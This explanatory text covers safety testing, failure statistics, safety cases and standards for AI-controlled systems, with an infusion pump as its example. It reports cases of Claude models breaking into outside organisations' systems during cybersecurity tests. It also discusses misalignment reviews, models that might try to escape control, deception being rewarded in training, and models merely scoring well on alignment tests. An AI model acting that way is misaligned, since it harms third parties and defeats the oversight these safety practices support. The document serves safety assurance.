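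Testing can do harm, because testers often switch protections off to study the model without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the real internet. Before such a test begins, a simple program should try to reach the outside world from inside the environment, and the test shouldn't start if the program succeeds.

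Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how hard it is to count missed dangers. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set that also had internet access and contained one incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but on that evidence alone, the search could still be missing up to half of such incidents, at 95% confidence.

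### Stops that nobody uses

An emergency stop may sit unused for years and break without anyone noticing. If it breaks on average λ times a year and engineers test and repair it every T years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is approximately

λT/2

because a fault lies hidden for half the interval on average. For a stop that breaks once in ten years, yearly tests leave a 5% chance that it won't work when somebody needs it. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.4%. To justify the 99% in the earlier calculation, the hospital would have to test the stop about every ten weeks.

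The formula covers only faults that the test can reveal. Pressing the button and seeing a light come on tests only the button. A full test starts with a planted alarm and ends when the model no longer controls the motor. In September 2026, OpenAI's stop failed somewhere between those two points.

Testing can itself make a pump less safe, for example, if a technician disconnects the stop and forgets to reconnect it. The hospital should therefore test pumps that aren't in use, one at a time, and have a second person confirm that each is back in its normal state.

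Staff drills need to be just as realistic. Nurses who know a drill is coming will stay near the pumps, so an announced drill measures the best they can do. A surprise drill during a busy night is more informative, but it needs a spare nurse to watch the real patients.

### How many successful trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule out such a large p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

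p ≈ 3/n

To support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Even if nurses answer in time in all of 20 drills, up to one in seven escalations could still go unanswered.

Each trial must be independent and resemble real use. A pump handles 30,000 proposals in three weeks, but proposals made in consecutive minutes for the same patient are nearly identical trials. Only dangerous proposals count when measuring how often the layers miss a danger. If one in 1,000 proposals is dangerous, 40 pumps would need about 17 months to handle 30,000 dangerous ones, and somebody would have to recognise each of them. Simulated patients speed this up, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

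Trial results also apply only to the system that was tested. After the hospital retrains the model or changes a rule, the team can rely on the old results only for parts that it shows the change can't affect, which is another reason to keep the monitor separate from the model.

Testing cannot practically show that a system meets much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper considered life-critical software, for which a common aviation target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night.

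They also examined the usual ways of avoiding such long tests. Engineers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the growing intervals between failures, but to predict such a low failure rate they would have to observe impractically long intervals. Multiplying the failure rates of several versions is valid only if the versions fail independently, which is the problem described earlier.

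Large AI services gather evidence much faster than aircraft do. A service that carries out a million actions a day completes three million trials in three days, which helps when targets are moderate. But the trials involve real users, the provider has to notice the failures, and the count starts again after each update.

### What an argument can add

If no test can demonstrate the required safety, engineers have to combine tests with reasoning. A proof can cover inputs that nobody tried. The pump's first two rules limit delivery to 0.76 millilitres in five minutes, even if the model is hostile, and no number of trials could give the same assurance. This limit holds only if the motor controller obeys the monitor, which engineers can test.

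Testers can also use reasoning to divide a strict target into modest ones. With 3,000 trials per layer, they can show that each of two layers misses at most one danger in 1,000. If the layers fail independently, the pair misses at most one in a million, which would take three million trials to show directly. But if the layers share a tenth of their failures, the pair misses about one danger in 10,000.

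The argument that a system is safe may itself be wrong. Suppose engineers conclude that a system fails once in a billion uses, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked something that makes it fail once in 100. The overall probability of failure per use is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A reviewer who looks for that mistake could therefore change the overall probability far more than engineers could by lowering the calculated failure rate further.

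### Safety cases

A safety case sets out such an argument for others to inspect. Part of one for the pump could look like this:

- *Main claim:* the pump is acceptably safe for adults receiving this drug on this ward.
- *Supporting claim:* no rate outside the doctor's order reaches the motor. *Evidence:* a proof of the monitor's rules and the results of fault injection.
- *Supporting claim:* after any single failure, the patient reaches a safe state within five minutes. *Evidence:* timed tests of the whole sequence.
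- *Assumption:* the pressure line and arm cuff rarely fail together. *Evidence:* maintenance records.
- *Withdrawal:* the case lapses if the two disagree more than a stated number of times a month.

The words "for adults" and "on this ward" limit the claim, so moving the pump to a children's ward requires a new safety case even if the code doesn't change.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper objects that AI developers have mostly adopted the term without the practice. In established industries, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases are made only at release, and amount to saying that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout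 its development, and tests are one part of the evidence.

The framework that Feakins and colleagues criticise comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. An argument based on the pump's layers is of the second kind.

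Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only approves what somebody has already decided. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

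Feakins and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic problem that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them, whereas an auditor can check whether the pump stops within a second.

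#### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In its account of managing frontier risk, OpenAI reported that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases, and that it now requires a review before a model passes from research to use by staff and another before release.

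According to Constantin, OpenAI also wants outsiders to assess the safety cases by asking whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Staff compliance is easy to overlook, but a safety case may assume that a person reviews every alert within 30 minutes, and its argument fails if nobody does.

#### An outside review of Anthropic's report

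Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has a similar structure. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

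The evaluation group METR reviewed this chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

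The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. An argument based on working safeguards could last longer, but only if somebody has tested those safeguards against the new kind of model. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the safety margin may be shrinking. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from models automating AI research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

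METR's October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. METR had much wider access to private data for the November review. A hospital would want that wider access for a review of its pumps, and a reviewer who can run tests as well as read about them.

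### What standards and law require

The general standard for safety-related electronics is *IEC 61508*. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a protection that has to act less than once a year, they are:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Failure-free trials to support the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
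| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The last column applies the 3/n rule. An arrangement that handles 92% of dangers fails on 8%, so it would meet only the lowest level. For software, the standard relies mostly on prescribed development methods, because software faults are design mistakes and don't come from wear at a steady rate. The tables of methods in its 2010 edition advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

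Two newer documents deal with AI directly. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes options and sets no requirements. It groups AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them, and discusses placing conventional supervision around a learned component. *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024), for road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument covering a vehicle's AI parts and for monitoring once the vehicle is on the road.

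The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". That wording suits the pump, because switching it off is not safe. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and covers attacks that corrupt training data.

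These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Neither article therefore binds the maker of such a pump yet, and neither sets a failure rate or a time limit for reaching the safe state. Article 15 requires the maker to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a hospital could not learn from that figure how long a patient would receive the wrong dose.
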